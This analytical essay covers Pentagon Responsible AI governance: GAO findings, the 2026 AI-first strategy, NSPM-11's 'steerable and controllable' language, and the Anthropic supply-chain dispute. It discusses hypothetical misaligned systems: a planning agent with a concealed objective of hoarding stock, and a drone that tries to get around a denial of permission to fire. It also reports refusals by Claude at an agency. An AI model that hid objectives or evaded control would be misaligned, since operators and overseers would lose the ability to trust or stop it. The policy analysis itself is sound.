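News accounts differ on GAO's finding about requirements. KJZZ reported that four officials told GAO their projects' requirements weren't "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", which could mean that the requirements conflicted with the tenets. EconoTimes reported that "no requirements" matched the tenets in these four cases, which means that none reflected them. The second reading is more likely, because few people would write a requirement that, for example, forbids monitoring. The omission still matters, because contractors build to the requirements and testers check against them.

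Two of the comments that GAO collected concern the traceable principle. One, from the Air Force, was that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency in their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that summarizes the review. The other, from the Marine Corps, was that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems.

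### Three people and a council that stopped meeting

Components that run into such problems are supposed to get help from the CDAO's Responsible AI Division and the working council of officials from across the department. A 2023 memorandum authorized ten positions for Responsible AI in the CDAO, including an AI ethicist. As of February 2026, only three were filled. That leaves three people for 378 reported uses, although the division was never meant to review each use itself. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the office's restructuring.

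The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials attributed this to other work, including the generative AI toolkit. Officials from four components said collaboration would have eased problems they faced during the gap. The Joint Staff, for example, had trouble coordinating its work on the Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to learn what other components were doing while it built its own oversight structure. GAO's survey ran during the last months of this gap, so some answers may reflect that respondents had no one to ask.

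As of April 2026, nearly four years after Hicks signed the Pathway, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were incomplete. The count doesn't account for difficulty, and the 35 finished tasks may be the easier ones. According to GAO, one of the first tasks that components completed was designating or hiring people to lead Responsible AI, which is far easier than building a way to monitor a system in the field.

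GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter that sets out its members' duties and how often it meets, and that the CDAO address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had not carried them out by 22 October, but that was only eight days after the report. The department's response to a December 2023 recommendation, that it set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce, gives more reason to doubt that it will act. It partly agreed and planned to finish one part of the work by September 2026, but as of September 2025 it had sent GAO no further information. GAO has now asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on that recommendation and an earlier one about who does what in AI projects.

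Both new recommendations concern the offices that support Responsible AI. Neither would require changes to the three projects with uncertain monitoring or the four whose requirements omitted the tenets.

Another reorganization may affect who carries out the principles. In fall 2026, Soldier Systems Daily (2026) published an announcement from a Department of War Super Intelligence Office, which supports the Maven Smart System and is supposed to help create an "SI-First" military.

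### The January 2026 strategy and the case for speed

Hegseth's strategy was one of three memoranda that the department issued on 9 January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In it he called for an "AI-first" force, set new timelines for development, and told the department to measure new AI by its effect on the mission.

He also changed the meaning of "Responsible AI", which had referred mainly to requirements the department set for itself. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", quoted by Defense One (2026), the strategy excludes models that developers have tuned ideologically in ways that interfere with truthful answers. As GAO summarizes it, Responsible AI now also means using models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The department was to put "any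 lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services.

Hegseth did not withdraw the five principles, and an office can follow both the principles and the strategy. But he told the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy, so the strategy takes precedence over the older guidance where the two conflict.

The department argues for speed because it is competing with adversaries. If an adversary fields better AI first, American troops may die because their own equipment arrived late, so a review that causes the delay can lead to deaths even if nobody records the connection. Suppose a defensive system would save three lives a month, and a three-month review has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 50 people. The delay would lead to nine deaths and the review would prevent five on average, so it would be better to skip the review. If the fault would kill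 200 people because the department had installed the system on four times as many ships, the review would prevent 20 deaths on average and be worth the delay.

So the argument depends on how likely a serious fault is, how many people it would kill, and whether the review would find it. The department's case can be stronger when the review would miss the fault. Three more months of ordinary trials, for example, would delay the planning agent without showing whether it hoards stock. The case is weaker when a short, targeted test would expose the fault, as testing the recognizer on a few pictures of snow would.

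Hegseth wrote in the strategy that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean whether a system pursues what people want, and in that sense the sentence accepts the risk of systems like the planning agent. But his speech at SpaceX three days later suggests he may have meant agreement among offices, since he made the same point right after complaining about staff and committee cycles that take months or years. The wording fits either reading, and a program manager under pressure could use it to justify ignoring both kinds of misalignment.

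Critics dispute that care and speed conflict. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because good testing shows troops a system's limits. The department similarly argued in the Pathway that trust speeds adoption. In a letter of 21 September 2026, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that recent events had raised their concern that agencies were putting faster adoption ahead of effective governance.

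Daniels is right about most faults. Troops will stop using a recognizer that mislabels trucks, and repairing its reputation would take longer than testing it properly. His argument is weaker for a planning agent with a concealed misaligned objective, because people would come to trust the agent before the objective showed, and any useful test would slow the agent down. In that case the department does face a trade-off and has to decide how much delay to accept.

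The strategy also affects how the department judges its own offices. It treats cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables, according to GovCIO Media. Both are easy to count, but neither gets worse when a fielded system does harm that goes unnoticed. An office trying to shorten cycle time and raise adoption has reason to field the planning agent quickly and little reason to spend two months testing it in one district.

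### "Steerable" and "controllable"

In early June 2026 President Trump replaced National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 policy on AI in national security, with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Secretary Hegseth can't cancel it because a presidential memorandum outranks anything he signs. It bans using AI for unauthorized or unlawful surveillance, holds commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties, and gives the department 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09.

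The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* treats the memorandum and an executive order from a few days earlier as part of a shift toward caution. The order invites developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review before release.

The memorandum's "assurance" pillar calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system works consistently, and a robust one keeps working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. A steerable system does what its users direct it to do, including when they change their minds, and a controllable one lets them limit or stop it.

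The recognizer fails the first pair of words when it snows. The promotion model could meet all four despite its bias, because it ranks officers consistently and its users can adjust it and switch it off. Hamilton's drone fails the second pair, and testers could discover this before anyone dies by denying it permission to fire in a simulation and seeing whether it tries to get around the denial. The 2020 clause on stopping systems applies only to deployed systems that have already shown unintended behavior, so the newer words are an improvement for the drone.

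The planning agent is harder to classify. It never disobeys an order. During its trials, if staff told it to send ammunition to a particular unit first, it would do so, and they would call it steerable. They need to know whether it would also do so without review, and the word "steerable" gives them no new way to find out. The 2026 wording also leaves out consequences. If the agent followed every instruction and units still ran short, it would have met the 2026 standard, although the 2020 text would cover the shortage as an unintended consequence.

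The two texts work better together than either does alone, because the 2026 wording comes closer to covering a misaligned objective that makes a system resist its users, and the 2020 wording comes closer to covering one that does harm while the system obeys.

Neither "governable" nor "traceable" specifies who should control an AI system. A company that trains a model shapes what it will and won't do long before any commander gives it an instruction.

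### Who may restrict or withdraw a system

Anthropic had loosened its terms to let the government use its model, Claude, for national security, but it kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk to the department's systems, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered its removal as soon as practical and within 180 days.

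The department's argument was partly about reliability. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms. The court found it reasonable for the department to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The court also gave weight to the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the version in government use after deployment, and Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

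A refusal by Claude in the middle of an operation would be behavior the department did not intend, even if Anthropic, its maker, did. Removing Claude was therefore consistent with the department's power under the governable principle to disengage a system. But disengagement can take much longer than the seconds needed to switch off a drone. The department allowed itself up to six months to remove a model that it and its contractors had built into their work.

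A vendor's limits can also protect the department. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare keeps a model out of the role where a wrong objective would do the most damage, even if no one has found the objective. The safeguard is weak in practice because the vendor may never learn how people on a classified network use its model. But without it, the department has to rely more on its own limits and tests.

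The department's objection is strongest against refusals that nobody can predict. A commander can plan around a written ban by using another system for that task, but not around a model that stops without warning. Written terms can also cause trouble, since the two sides may disagree about whether a particular operation counts as autonomous warfare and may discover this just before it starts. The department can also argue that the military's lawful uses of a tool should be decided by officials who answer to voters, not by a company.

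On the other side, 17 former national security officials asked the court on 20 October to reconsider. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to such a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also called the official reasons a pretext, because Hegseth had announced the decision four days before he made the formal determination. The June memorandum also lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy.

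In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one statute was unlawful and was made in retaliation for Anthropic speaking out. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the exclusion under a different statute by two votes to one, and held that the government did not have to show any hostile intent. The exclusion remains in force because the two rulings concern separate laws. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case. A vendor that runs its own model could still cut off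 the department's access, but unless the ruling changes, it would risk losing the department and its contractors as customers.
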